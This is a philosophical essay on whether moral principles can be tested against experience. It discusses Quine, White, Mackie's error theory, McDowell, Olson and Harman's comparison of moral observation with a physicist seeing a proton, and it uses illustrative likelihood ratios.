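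The row about classification is the most surprising, because there a moral feeling counts against what looks like a factual belief. White defended this by comparing it to a physicist's right to revise logic after an experiment. But the mother's feelings are no evidence about whether a fetus belongs to the human species, which is a question for biologists. The revision is more plausible if "human being" here means something like "being with a full right to life". In that case premise 3 is a moral claim, and the mother has used her feeling to revise one moral belief instead of another.

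Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, defends the same kind of holism with an example that doesn't depend on feelings. Suppose we believe that our gardener is always morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. These beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook, so if we then see him kill the cook, at least one of them is false. Müller adds that people who were sure enough of both beliefs could reasonably suspect a flaw in the forensic evidence against the gardener. The example shows that moral beliefs have factual consequences when we combine them, but it gives us little help in testing the principle about killing. Everyone who saw the murder would revise their opinion of the gardener, which presumably rested on his conduct up to then, and hardly anyone would wonder whether killing is wrong.

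### Quine's observation sentences

Quine did not want this extension of his doctrine. Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, his only essay devoted to ethics, imagines a dog lying idle while a turnip sits behind a tree, perhaps because it does not know the turnip is there, or perhaps because it does not want one. Quine thought all motivation combines belief and valuation in this way. According to Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, he held that people learn both, but differently. We adjust our sense of which events resemble each other when our predictions fail. We acquire moral values through reward and punishment, and by coming to prize for their own sake things we first wanted as means. Values diverge because parents and communities do not all reward the same things.

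Quine wrote that when values conflict, one regrets "the methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientist can check a prediction against the course of nature, which does not depend on the theory. We can watch someone act, but can judge the act's morality "only by our moral standards themselves". He added that science can claim some correspondence to the facts because of its links with observation, while ethics can rely only on coherence among its own claims.

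White replied in an essay of 1986, and Quine answered him in the same volume. If two factual beliefs conflict with a moral one, and all three are empirical, we should be able to say what observable consequences each has. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) illustrates such consequences with mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pink crystal and name it litholite. A hypothesis about its chemistry, together with what they already know, implies that whenever they heat a piece above 180°C, it gives off hydrogen sulfide. They can recognize litholite by sight and the gas by smell, and they can read a thermometer. So the consequence has the form "whenever this, that", where both halves are observation sentences.

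An observation sentence, for Quine, meets these conditions:

- It is true on some occasions and false on others, unlike "men are mortal".
- People who witness the occasion agree or disagree with it outright, without investigating further.
- Every witness who knows the language gives the same verdict.

"It's raining" qualifies as an observation sentence because competent speakers of English standing in the same street will all accept it or all reject it. A report of one's own feelings does not qualify, since other witnesses cannot confirm it.

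In his 1986 reply, Quine tried "That's outrageous" on the most favourable cases he could think of, such as someone beating a disabled person or stealing a wreath. He allowed that everyone might condemn these acts on sight. He argued that the sentence was still not an observation sentence, because people also apply it to many acts that they cannot judge without information that other witnesses lack. If a man in a restaurant takes an expensive coat from the rack and leaves, one diner may find this outrageous while another, who saw him arrive in the coat, does not, even though both saw him take it and both speak perfect English. People looking at the same weather rarely disagree in this way about whether it is raining.

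Quine attributed the difference to the distinction between sensation and emotion. The same scene reliably produces similar sensations in different people, but the same moral emotion only in people who share the relevant background beliefs. If "That's outrageous" is not an observation sentence, then a moral principle does not imply any sentence of the form "whenever this, that" whose second half is moral, and White's mother is not in the same position as the chemist.

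Quine's point about observation does not by itself imply anything about truth, so it does not make him an ally of Ayer. Ayer could move from "unverifiable" to "neither true nor false" because he held the verification principle, but Quine had rejected the idea that each meaningful sentence has to be verifiable by itself. Tersman (1998), in *Quine on Ethics*, and Jay Campbell read Quine as a non-cognitivist, while Feleppa, in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, finds him apparently committed to both non-cognitivism and its denial. Alican thinks he had no particular loyalty to either.

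### White's and Flanagan's replies

White answered Quine in a 2002 essay, reprinted in *From a Philosophical Point of View* (2005). He started from Quine's admission that sentences can be more or less observational. Quine's example of a borderline case is "That's a swan", which someone may have used without trouble for years before seeing a black one. White argued that if we require agreement among only most speakers, "That's outrageous" counts as observational in favourable cases. He also pointed out that scientists rely on specialist knowledge. A physicist who says "That's green" because an instrument has detected a certain wavelength is using information that most English speakers don't have.

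The appeal to specialists is weaker than it looks. Quine agreed that "hydrogen sulfide is escaping" is observational enough for chemists, though not for everyone. But he thought that if scientists kept asking each other for further evidence, they would nearly always reach something any witness could confirm. A layperson who doubts the physicist's "That's green" can look at the dial, whereas someone who doubts that a blow was outrageous can only confirm that it landed, which nobody disputed in the case of the commuters who saw the shove either.

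Pihlström objects that if moral evidence consists in what most members of a community are disposed to say, the resulting ethics is relativistic. White accepted a degree of cultural relativism, but a realist cannot accept it so easily. In a community that thoroughly approved of slavery, most speakers would see nothing outrageous in a slave auction, and by White's relaxed standard their verdict would count as an observation in favour of slavery.

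Owen Flanagan, a naturalist like Quine, had attacked the infirmity thesis in 1982 and again in 1988. He thought that moral codes meet experience through the consequences of acts, since we can try out an idea of the good life and see how well it works. He also saw an inconsistency in Quine, who had taught that sentences meet experience only as a system and then faulted moral sentences for not meeting it well enough.

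Roger Gibson defended Quine on both points, and *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola 2012) reconstructs the exchange. Gibson denied the inconsistency because Quine had warned readers not to overstate his holism and held that observation sentences have empirical content individually. As for consequences, experience can show that a policy of honesty produces trust, but it can't show that trust is worth having unless we assume some further end. That end needs justifying in turn, so some ends always remain that no consequence has justified. Gibson's answer on consequences seems right, and it applies to the mother as well. Oyedola and Oyedola accept his criticisms of Flanagan but still reject the charge of infirmity, because they think ethics and science have different aims and should not be compared.

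Flanagan's better argument was that Quine had chosen a poor example. Beating someone and stealing a wreath look nothing alike, and "outrageous" is so general that speakers apply it less consistently than more specific words. Flanagan instead proposed a sentence saying that it is cruel of a particular man to be torturing a disabled person, and claimed that it is about as observational as "That's a rabbit". Campbell objected in 1996 that this sentence combines a report of torture with "That's cruel", and that only the report is an observation sentence. People who agree that this man is cruel may disagree about the next case because their background information differs.

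Sinclair thinks Campbell's objection comes too late, because by the 1990s Quine had accepted that all observation sentences depend to some extent on theory. Dependence on background beliefs therefore cannot by itself disqualify a sentence as observational. Quine still needed a class of highly observational sentences, which leave little room for error and which a child can learn largely by hearing them used in the right circumstances. Sinclair concedes that "That's outrageous" fails this standard and doubts that "That's cruel" meets it. His candidate is "That's bad", which a small child can begin to use correctly by learning from a parent's reactions.

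He is probably right that children learn "That's bad" in this way, but this doesn't make the sentence a reliable way to detect badness. If a child learns "rabbit" from a careless parent, talking to other people and eventually seeing rabbits will correct the mistake. But a child who learns "bad" in a household that condemns left-handedness will sincerely apply it to left-handed people, and the training will have worked as well as in any other household. The ease of learning a sentence shows that it is closely tied to some feature of the child's surroundings, which in this case may be what the parents disapprove of.

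### Feelings that depend on the principle under test

Even Sinclair, who defends White, gives up White's central claim about feelings. White described moral principles as a bridge from sensations to feelings of obligation. The mother sees what she has done, applies a principle, and feels guilty or doesn't. Her feeling therefore depends heavily on other beliefs, including the principle, and Sinclair concludes that it can't serve as an observation. He allows that feelings can still support a moral claim by fitting in with other beliefs. Early in the paper he speaks of a "partial vindication" of White, and at the end he calls White "largely vindicated". "Partial" suits his argument better, since he has replaced the evidence White proposed with a different kind.

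Suppose the mother absorbed the principle about killing in childhood, and now feels guilty with probability 0.9 whenever she breaks it, whether or not it is true. Then her guilt has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and is no evidence that the principle is true. The absence of guilt also has a ratio of 1 (0.1 / 0.1). Rawls's safeguard does not help, because it excludes only the conscious use of a principle, and the mother may feel guilty without consciously thinking of the principle.

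White's test works if her feelings respond to wrongness itself. Suppose she feels guilty with probability 0.8 if what she did was wrong and 0.3 if it was not. Then the absence of guilt has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, so the odds that she did wrong fall to less than a third of their previous value.

White could say that the example supports him. The mother believes the principle but does not feel what it led her to expect, so something else must be affecting her feelings. This fairly answers the charge that moral feelings merely echo the principles people already hold. But a feeling can be independent of the principle without being sensitive to wrongness. Her feelings may instead come from relief, worry about the children she already has, or friends telling her that she did nothing wrong.

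Chemists know that litmus responds to acid because they can identify acids in other ways, for example by their reactions with metals, and compare the results. To calibrate moral feelings, we would need a way to identify wrong acts without relying on moral feelings or judgements, and nobody has one. We can compare one person's feelings with another's, or with that person's own feelings on a calmer day, much as Rawls recommended. This helps to remove individual bias, but it would miss any error that everyone shares. Some conflicts may also remain after these comparisons. Pihlström mentions tragic situations in which a person feels bound both to kill and not to kill, and doubts that any reorganization of beliefs would resolve them. Müller replies in effect that scientists live with anomalies too, and that ethics just has more of them.

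Comparing people's feelings can show that they are stable and widely shared, but not why people have them. Under Harman's 1977 requirement, a moral observation can count as evidence only if a moral fact helps to explain it.

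## Mackie on perceiving objective values, 1977–2014

Harman's requirement raises the question of how an act's wrongness could affect someone who sees the act. J. L. Mackie thought that it couldn't, because no act has the kind of wrongness that people attribute to it. He defended this view, known as error theory, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who call an act wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, and that emotivism and naturalist definitions both leave this out.

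Mackie summed up his case in one long sentence, which The Secular Frontier's *What Is the Logical Structure of Mackie's Anti-Moral Realism Argument?* (2014) divides into five considerations. Moral codes vary with ways of life. Objective values would have a peculiar power to guide and motivate action. It is unclear how they could depend on natural features, and how anyone could know about them or that dependence. Finally, we can explain why people would believe in objective values even if there were none.

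Mackie never explained how the five considerations fit together. One way to combine them is to use odds, as in the litmus example. Before we consider anyone's moral experience, the strangeness of objective values lowers the odds that they exist. If people would have that experience whether or not objective values exist, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the odds stay low.

### Facts with authority over action

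Mackie called his main argument the argument from queerness, using "queer" to mean strange. Its metaphysical half concerns what objective values would be, and its epistemological half concerns how we would detect them.

On the metaphysical side, Mackie claimed that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The fact that a stove is hot gives you a reason to keep your hand off it if you don't want a burn. But people think that the wrongness of stealing gives a thief a reason to stop even if the thief doesn't want to. Mackie's model for such a fact was Plato's Form of the Good, which people pursue once they know it. A good thing would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, and a wrong act would have "not-to-be-doneness".

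The lecture notes in Harvard's *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) give the argument the same form as the case against phlogiston:

1. If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So moral values do not exist.

Some realists reject premise 1. In *Moral Vision*, McNaughton (1988) describes a realist who thinks of morality as a system of rules for promoting human welfare. On this view, someone indifferent to other people could know all the moral facts and have no reason to act on them.

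Strangeness alone can't establish premise 2. In *The Argument from Queerness*, Lillehammer points out that defenders of the argument may themselves have to believe in quarks and black holes. He reads the argument as a plea for parsimony, on which we should not believe in objective values because our best account of the world doesn't include them. Astronomers accept black holes because the motion of stars near the centre of our galaxy is hard to explain without them. So even the metaphysical half of the argument depends partly on whether objective values would help to explain anything.

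The meaning of "objectively prescriptive" also matters. On the interpretation in the Harvard notes, recognizing a value necessarily motivates a person to act on it. Anyone who recognized that stealing is wrong would then feel some pull against it, so a thief who feels none would be apparent counterevidence. The realist could reply that this thief hasn't recognized the wrongness, but we could check that only with some sign of recognition other than the motive. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, takes "prescriptive" to mean "normative", which does not require that values motivate anyone. If the wrongness of stealing gives people a reason not to steal even when they feel no pull, a thief who feels none is no evidence either way.

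### Seeing that cruelty is wrong

Mackie claimed that we could be aware of objective values only through "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition", which he did not think we had. Peoples quotes Mackie's list of the ordinary ways of knowing, which includes the senses, introspection, inference, conceptual analysis, and framing and confirming explanatory hypotheses. Mackie thought that we could not learn through any combination of these that a fact has authority over what we do. Peoples notes that a realist can reply that we do learn some moral facts in one of these ordinary ways. Naturalists usually say we learn them by framing and confirming explanatory hypotheses.

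Mackie considered an act of deliberate cruelty, such as causing pain just for fun. He argued that the wrongness does not follow logically from the cruelty. He also denied that the two merely occur together, since the act is wrong *because* it is cruel. He asked "just what in the world" this "because" stands for.

Mackie argued that a faculty for seeing wrongness would not be enough. Suppose a woman watches a boy pull the legs off a frog for fun. She can see the boy and the frog and hear the boy laugh. If she could also sense wrongness, but not what it depended on, she would be like someone who smells gas without knowing where it is coming from. To know that the boy's cruelty is wrong, she would have to perceive the natural features that make the act cruel, the wrongness, and the link between them. Mackie thought it would be much simpler to replace the wrongness with a response in her, caused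 by her noticing the natural features.

The link between cruelty and wrongness is an instance of supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Moberger (2019), in *The Mackiean Supervenience Challenge*, explains why it is a particular problem for non-naturalists. It isn't puzzling that anything ten millimetres long must be one centimetre long, because these are the same property. Health takes different physical forms in different organisms, but it is nothing over and above them. A naturalist can say something similar about wrongness. Non-naturalists think that wrongness is a fundamentally different kind of property from cruelty, so they have to accept a necessary link between unlike things. Saying that cruelty *makes* an act wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the making would itself have to hold necessarily between unlike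 things.

Supervenience also rules out an obvious way to test the woman's faculty. A chemist can check that litmus responds to acid by dipping it into an acid and then into a neutral liquid that looks the same. But nobody can show her two acts that are alike in every natural respect, only one of which is wrong, because no such pair exists. We can therefore always attribute her reaction to the natural features alone. Two physically identical bodies are likewise equally healthy, and doctors can still detect illness, but they don't need to claim that illness is anything beyond the state of the body.

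### Reading feelings into their objects

Mackie still had to explain why wrongness seems to be in the act. Joyce's *Patterns of objectification* quotes his answer, that we have a "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". Mackie took the idea from Hume, who wrote of the mind's "great propensity to spread itself on external objects". In one of Mackie's examples, the look and smell of a fungus disgust us, and we are inclined to think that the fungus has a quality of foulness. Similarly, the woman feels revulsion when she sees what the boy is doing, and her revulsion seems to her like awareness of something in the act.

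Mackie thought that moral feelings also have a social source. A society can't function unless most of its members keep their promises and refrain from violence, so members pressure one another to do so. Each person internalizes the pressure and applies it to others, and the demand no longer seems to come from anyone in particular. People also want their moral judgements to have authority over others, which gives them a motive to treat morality as objective. And in societies that used to believe in a divine lawgiver, the idea of a moral law may have survived the loss of that belief.

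Joyce suggests that objectification may provide a further argument for error theory, besides the better-known ones from queerness and relativity. By itself, it doesn't show that there are no values. A psychologist can explain why nervous hikers see snakes in long grass, even though a snake is sometimes there. But objectification does mean that we can't infer that values exist just because wrongness seems to be in the act.

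### Two worlds with the same experiences

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who held that moral sentences prescribe actions, doubted that the dispute about objective values was real. He asked readers to imagine two worlds whose people care about exactly the same things, one containing objective values and the other with those values annihilated, and he could see no difference between them.

Mackie conceded that it is logically possible for people to go on valuing things "in just the same way whether there are objective values or not". But he insisted that a world with objective values differs from one without them, because something backs up people's concern only in the first. He compared Hare, who denied this, to positivists who see no difference between a world of material things and a world that contains only minds having the same experiences. Because Mackie rejected positivism, he could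 call moral realism false, whereas Ayer would have called the dispute meaningless.

But Mackie's concession suggests that we can't tell from our moral experience whether we live in a world with objective values. A reviewer of his and Harman's books in The New York Review of Books described the same objection, that even if there were real values, moral argument would go on as before and no moral problem would be easier to solve, so we can dismiss them "as explaining nothing".

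The objection requires more than the logical possibility of moral experience in a world without values. It is logically possible for litmus to turn red in water, but a red strip is still good evidence of acid. Moral experience has a likelihood ratio of 1 only if it is just as probable in a world without values as in a world with them. Mackie thinks it is because of his account of objectification.

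Suppose we find his account only partly convincing. We might think that people would experience cruelty as objectively wrong with probability 0.9 if there were objective values and 0.6 if there were not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who found objective values so strange that they began with odds of 1 to 20 on their existence would then move to 1.5 to 20, or a probability of about 7%.

Even a ratio of 1 would not support error theory, so Mackie's case depends heavily on his reasons for setting the initial odds low.

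### Price's list of things we do not perceive

Mackie thought that a realist's best reply to the argument from queerness was to point to other things that we know about but don't perceive. He credited the idea to the eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher Richard Price, who argued that the senses do not give us our ideas of number, identity, substance, necessity or causation. For example, you can see one billiard ball hit another and the second ball move, but you can't see that it *had* to move. If we know about necessity, we have some source of knowledge besides the senses, and moral knowledge may come from it too.

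Mackie answered that a full reply would have to show how we can build each of these ideas out of experience. He thought this was possible for most of them, but he did not attempt it in the book. He held that any ideas that resisted such an account should be rejected along with objective values.

Mackie promises an empirical account of most of the ideas on Price's list but doesn't give one. If number resists such an account, his argument would count against number as well as objective values. But these ideas have a connection with experience that Price didn't need to mention. For example, someone who puts two coins into a purse that already holds three expects to count five when they empty it. Whether or not we perceive numbers, we constantly use them to make successful predictions. So Price's comparison shows only that moral knowledge could exist without a sense organ for it. It doesn't supply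 any evidence from experience for moral claims, which realists who model ethics on science still need.

### Values and colours

McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, agreed with Mackie that in ordinary moral thought we seem to be responding to something in the world. He thought Mackie's mistake was to model values on properties like shape, which things have regardless of how they appear to anyone. If values were like shapes, it would be bizarre for them to make demands on us. McDowell thought colour was a better model. Roughly, for a tomato to be red is for it to look red to normal people in normal light. We can't understand redness without some idea of how red things look, but the tomato is still red when nobody is looking at it. Likewise, wrongness could be a real feature of acts that only beings with emotions like ours can notice.

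This would not have reassured Mackie, because he thought we project colours too. Following John Locke, he held that nothing in physical objects resembles colour as we see it.

López de Sa's *Values vs. secondary qualities* (2006) identifies two ways to interpret McDowell's comparison of values with colours. One vindicates realism but fails to answer Mackie, while the other answers Mackie but puts realism at risk. The problem arises because colours depend on us in a way that values, according to realists, do not. If wrongness is just a power to cause disapproval in normal people, it is not strange and we could detect it with a survey. But then cruelty would stop being wrong if normal people came to enjoy it. To avoid this, McDowell noted that a wrong act *merits* disapproval, whereas a red thing merely causes us to see red. Cruelty would then remain wrong however people changed. But a property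 that merits a response whatever we feel seems to have the authority that Mackie found queer.

### Taking moral experience at face value

McNaughton, who owes much to McDowell, argues that we should presume that things are as we experience them until we have a weighty reason to think otherwise. He compares this to the presumption of innocence, with the burden of proof on the sceptic. If neither side wins, he thinks we should prefer realism because it fits our experience better.

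McNaughton also denies that moral observation needs a mysterious faculty. If we could see only colours and shapes, we would never see that a cliff is dangerous or that a friend is worried. Since we do see such things, McNaughton thinks we can also see that children who throw stones at an injured animal are being cruel. This takes a suitable range of emotions, but no extra sense organ. Later work on moral perception, such as McGrath's *Moral knowledge by perception* (2004), develops the idea that ordinary perception can give us moral knowledge.

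McNaughton answers the demand for a sense organ well, but he leaves out the authority that troubled Mackie. Mackie could agree that we see the children's cruelty, if "cruelty" just means causing pain for fun, and deny that we see any reason against it that applies whatever the children want. McNaughton's other examples are also easier to check. We can find out whether a cliff is dangerous from what happens to people who climb it, and we can ask our friend whether anything is wrong.

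McNaughton's attack on projection is more original. He can see roughly how projection might work with colour. A person's inner image of the grass is green, and the person wrongly supposes that the grass is green in the same way. But according to non-cognitivists, feelings and desires don't represent anything, so it is hard to see how anyone could mistake one for a property of an act. McNaughton complains that philosophers talk of "gilding and staining" the world with our feelings but never explain the metaphor.

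The complaint is fair, but it does not show that projection never happens. Someone who gets food poisoning from oysters may find them revolting for years. The revulsion seems to be a response to something about the oysters, although they taste the same as before. We can know that feelings affect how things seem without knowing how they do it.

Simon Blackburn defended projection on the ground that it requires only "a natural world, and patterns of reaction to it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*). Unlike Mackie, he did not think that projection involves a mistake. His view, quasi-realism, is that people who express attitudes can legitimately talk as though there were moral facts. On this view, someone who says that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is expressing disapproval of cruelty in that situation too.

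If Blackburn is right, even our conviction that wrongness is independent of our attitudes is no evidence against non-cognitivism, since quasi-realists have the same conviction. McNaughton and Blackburn largely agree about what moral experience is like, but they disagree about whether to prefer a theory that takes it at face value or one that posits less, and more moral experience wouldn't help them decide.

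### Olson on what makes moral facts queer

Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) separates four arguments that people have found in Mackie's discussion of queerness. They concern supervenience, moral knowledge, motivation, and what Olson calls irreducible normativity. He defends only the argument from irreducible normativity.

A fact is irreducibly normative, in this sense, if it counts in favour of doing something, and its doing so does not consist in anything else, such as the agent's desires or the rules of some activity. There is nothing mysterious about the rules of chess. Moving a bishop along a file is incorrect by those rules, but someone with no interest in playing chess can ignore them. Moral reasons, if there are any, apply to people whatever they want and whatever activities they take part in. Olson thinks this is what makes moral facts queer.

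Olson's restatement of Mackie's argument does not appeal to an odd faculty for perceiving values, or to supervenience, which Olson regards as a conceptual truth. He argues that we would doubt whether someone who ignored supervenience understood moral words. Moberger replies that a conceptual truth of this kind would not explain why any particular natural property necessarily comes with a non-natural one.

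The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* also treats the epistemological half of Mackie's argument as dependent on the metaphysical half. We need a strange faculty to detect moral facts only if we have already shown that moral facts are strange. If wrongness is a natural property, ordinary methods may be enough to detect it. If we can know about non-natural properties by reflection, as many people think we know about numbers, a faculty for doing so is not unique to ethics.

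So the perceptual half can't establish error theory by itself. Moberger points out, in another context, that we have conclusive reason not to accept that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and equally conclusive reason not to deny it. There is nothing queer about an even number of stars, but we have no way to find out whether the number is even. Similarly, if wrongness were an equally ordinary property that had no effect on anyone's experience, we should suspend judgement about which acts are wrong rather than conclude that none are.

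That would still be a serious problem for a realist who wants to test moral claims against experience, even if there is nothing queer about wrongness.

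## Harman's burning cat and the proton, 1977

Gilbert Harman, writing in the same year as Mackie, argued that moral facts seem to have no effect on anyone's experience, and left aside how strange such facts would be. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he asks whether people can test moral principles "out in the world", as scientists test theirs. He concedes a good deal to the moral realist before answering.

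### Five patients and Room 306

Harman starts with the principle that if you can have either five people alive and one dead or five dead and one alive, you should always choose the first. Suppose you are an emergency room doctor and six accident victims arrive. You can save the most badly injured one only by devoting everything to him and letting the others die, or you can let him die and save the other five. It seems right to save the five, so this case confirms the principle.

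Suppose you have five patients, each dying for lack of a different organ. A healthy man in Room 306 has come in for routine tests, and his tissue matches all of theirs. The principle tells you to cut him up and distribute his organs. Harman says that surely you must not, so the principle has failed a test.

Rawls could have described the test in the same way. Harman worries that it compares the principle only with our feelings about imagined cases. Physicists also run thought experiments, relying on a sense of what should happen that comes from long familiarity with current theory. But they can then do real experiments, and it isn't clear what a moral philosopher could do instead.

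One way to test moral claims might be to look at real acts. In Harman's example, you come round a corner and see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set fire to it. Harman says you don't have to work out that this is wrong, because "you can see that it is wrong". He then asks whether you react this way because the act is actually wrong or only because of a moral sense you acquired from your upbringing.

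### Why there are moral observations

Harman does not dismiss the reaction because it depends on upbringing, since even seeing that some children are burning a cat requires a good deal of theory about childhood, animals, gasoline and fire. If an observation is any opinion that results directly from perception, "that's wrong" can be an observation as easily as "that's a cat".

Moral observations in this sense can conflict with a principle the observer accepts. Sometimes people then keep the principle and decide they were biased, and sometimes they revise it. Scientists face the same kind of choice, so Harman sees no difference so far between ethics and science.

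Harvard's *Lecture 5* (2022) points out that, on Harman's definition, a person can observe that something is so even when it isn't. By that standard, a child brought up to condemn left-handedness also makes moral observations. A realist therefore gains nothing from the concession that people make moral observations alone.

### Two chains of explanation

Harman compares the onlooker with a physicist testing a theory with a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought supports the theory only if it is reasonable to explain it partly by the presence of a proton. If the physicist's training and expectations alone would explain the thought equally well, it is not evidence of a proton, and so does not support the theory.

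| Link in the chain | The physicist | The onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| From principle to fact | The theory explains why a proton is passing through the chamber. | The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong explains why burning the cat is wrong. |
| From fact to visible event | The proton causes the vapour trail. | The wrongness does not seem to cause the fire or anything else the onlooker can see. |
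| From visible event to thought | Light from the trail reaches the physicist, whose training leads to the thought "There goes a proton." | Light from the scene reaches the onlooker, whose upbringing leads to the thought "That's wrong." |

The chain on the right breaks at the second link. The third link is much the same in both chains, so Harman can accept that all observation depends on theory and still find a difference. To explain why the onlooker thinks "That's wrong", we need to assume that the children are burning a cat and that the onlooker has certain moral principles, but whether those principles are true seems irrelevant.

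Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, explains why this link matters for settling disputes. Suppose two physicists disagree about whether a gas emits protons under certain conditions. One says it must, because gases always do under conditions of that kind. The other can reject the generalization, since they have only compared one belief with another. But if they agree that protons leave trails, they can set up the conditions and look for a trail, which is something beyond the conditions themselves.

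In ethics, the facts we cite as evidence that an act was wrong are usually the facts that made it wrong. We say that burning the cat was wrong because it caused agony and the children did it for fun. The wrongness did not cause the agony or the children's motive in the way that a proton causes a vapor trail. Someone who knows all about the cat's agony and still doubts that the act was wrong has no similar effect to look for.

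According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Harman claims that an explanation citing moral facts is never better than some rival that doesn't cite them. This is stronger than the claim that we could explain the onlooker's judgement without mentioning wrongness. We could also explain the physicist's thought without mentioning protons, for example by supposing that a prankster tampered with the chamber. As the notes point out, if the mere availability of such explanations supported scepticism about moral facts, it would support scepticism about physical facts too.

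Pomona College's *Moral and Scientific Observations* (2022) raises the objection to Harman that the physicist's psychology might be enough to explain his observation, since experiments have seemed to confirm many false theories. It also gives a good reply. Ernest Rutherford expected alpha particles, which are heavy and fast, to pass through thin metal with only slight deflections, but his colleagues found that some of them bounced back. Rutherford's expectations can't explain a result that astonished him. People's moral reactions can surprise them too, as the Room 306 case surprises people who thought they should always save the greater number. But this surprise can come from a conflict within a person's own moral sensibility, so it is much weaker evidence of something outside the person.

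### Two senses of "observation"

A realist might object that moral principles do explain observations, since the principle about unnecessary suffering explains why it is wrong to burn the cat. Harman replies that "observation" can mean either what someone observes, in this case that the act is wrong, or the event of thinking so. Joel Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, calls these "observeds" and "observings".

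Harman agrees that moral principles can explain what is observed, and that we can use such observations to test them. If burning the cat is wrong, that is evidence that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. But the principle doesn't seem to explain why the onlooker thought the act was wrong when they did. In physics, the theory helps explain both why the proton is there and why the physicist thinks it is.

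Harman's argument has to concern the second sense because using the first would assume what is in dispute. Someone who denies that moral facts exist will not accept "burning the cat was wrong" as data, but will accept that the onlooker thought so. Similarly, someone who doubts that protons exist can accept that a physicist reported seeing one and ask what best explains the report.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

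Harman writes about explanation and gives no probabilities, but we can illustrate his point with made-up figures. Suppose a visible trail forms with probability 0.9 if there is a proton and 0.05 if there isn't, and the physicist thinks "There goes a proton" with probability 0.99 on seeing a trail and never otherwise. The thought then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 if there is a proton and 0.05 × 0.99 if there isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 18. The 0.99, which reflects the physicist's training, cancels out, so the ratio differs from 1 only because protons affect whether trails form.

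Now imagine someone who knows exactly what the children did but hasn't decided whether it was wrong, and who wonders whether the onlooker's reaction is any help. If the onlooker's upbringing makes the judgement 99% probable whether or not the act is wrong, the likelihood ratio is

0.99 / 0.99 = 1.

The judgement is then no evidence about whether the act was wrong, though it is still good evidence about the onlooker's moral views. Someone who had only heard the onlooker cry out "That's wrong!" would also have evidence that something like cruelty was happening round the corner.

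Upbringing can change how people react to similar acts. Pomona College quotes a letter from about 1645, during the English Civil War, in which the defender of a besieged town describes tying burning matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and driving them at the enemy, which he calls "recreation". Perhaps he enjoyed the enemy's panic more than the animals' suffering, but he doesn't seem to have seen anything wrong with what he did. The letter supports Harman's view that upbringing matters, but it doesn't show that nothing else does. Seeing a proton in a cloud chamber also depends on training in physics.

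The ratio of 1 also depends on taking the onlooker's upbringing as given. We can also ask why so many parents teach their children to condemn cruelty. Suppose, again for illustration, that people are 80% likely to have such an upbringing if cruelty is wrong and 50% likely if it is not, and that those who do will condemn the burning with probability 0.99, and the rest with probability 0.1. The judgement then has a probability of about 0.81 if cruelty is wrong and 0.55 if it is not, and the ratio rises to about 1.5. So Harman's argument also requires that moral truths don't help to explain why people have the moral sensibilities they have, which he seems to assume. This is plausible, because it is hard to see how the wrongness of cruelty could influence parents except through their beliefs about it, but a realist is entitled to dispute it.

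### Perverse children, black holes and numbers

Harman considers an apparent exception, in which children set fire to a cat because doing so is wrong. The wrongness would then seem to explain the act, and so indirectly explain what the onlooker sees. Harman thinks this is probably an illusion, since the children's belief that the act is wrong explains why they did it. They would have done the same if their belief had been false.

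This reply is right but incomplete, because beliefs are often caused by the facts they are about. A hiker runs because she believes there is a bear, and she believes it because there is one. The wrongness is idle only if it also plays no part in explaining why the children believe that burning cats is wrong, which is again the assumption about upbringing.

Harman allows that some scientific hypotheses can't be tested by direct observation. His example is black holes, which emit no signal from inside, so the evidence for them has to be indirect. Because his claim is about science and ethics as a whole, a realist can't answer him by pointing out that some respectable parts of physics are remote from experience.

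Mathematics is a harder case for Harman. We can't be in causal contact with the number 12, so relations among numbers cannot affect our senses any more than moral facts can. Harman doesn't have to reject arithmetic along with ethics, though, because he requires only that facts help to explain observations, not that they affect observers. Physicists routinely use mathematics to explain what they observe, as when they derive the orbit of Venus from Newton's laws, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. Scientists never seem to need moral principles to explain observations.

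The comparison shows that a moral claim could meet Harman's standard without explaining any moral judgement. According to the Harvard notes, it would be enough for the claim to help explain some non-moral fact, so Harman's focus on moral observations is misleading. On this reading, his crucial claim is that we don't need moral facts to explain any non-moral fact.

Harman's defence of mathematics does not cover higher set theory, which studies infinite collections far beyond anything physicists use. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, notes that higher set theory does not seem to help explain any observation. Quine, who justified mathematics by its use in science, dismissed it as "mathematical recreation". Anyone who thinks that higher set theory describes facts therefore can't reject moral facts merely because they explain no observations.

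Clarke-Doane also distinguishes justifying our beliefs from explaining their reliability. The use of arithmetic in physics may give us a good argument for believing it, but it doesn't explain how mathematicians' beliefs match facts about numbers that exist independently of them. If Harman's contrast is correct, people who believe in electrons have to work hard to avoid believing in numbers, but they can reject moral facts without any obvious inconsistency. This doesn't show that moral beliefs are false, or even that nothing else could justify them.

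### Nihilism or reduction

Harman's second chapter considers whether to accept what he calls nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, moral truths or moral knowledge. Nihilism would neatly explain why moral facts don't help to explain observations, since facts that don't exist can't explain anything.

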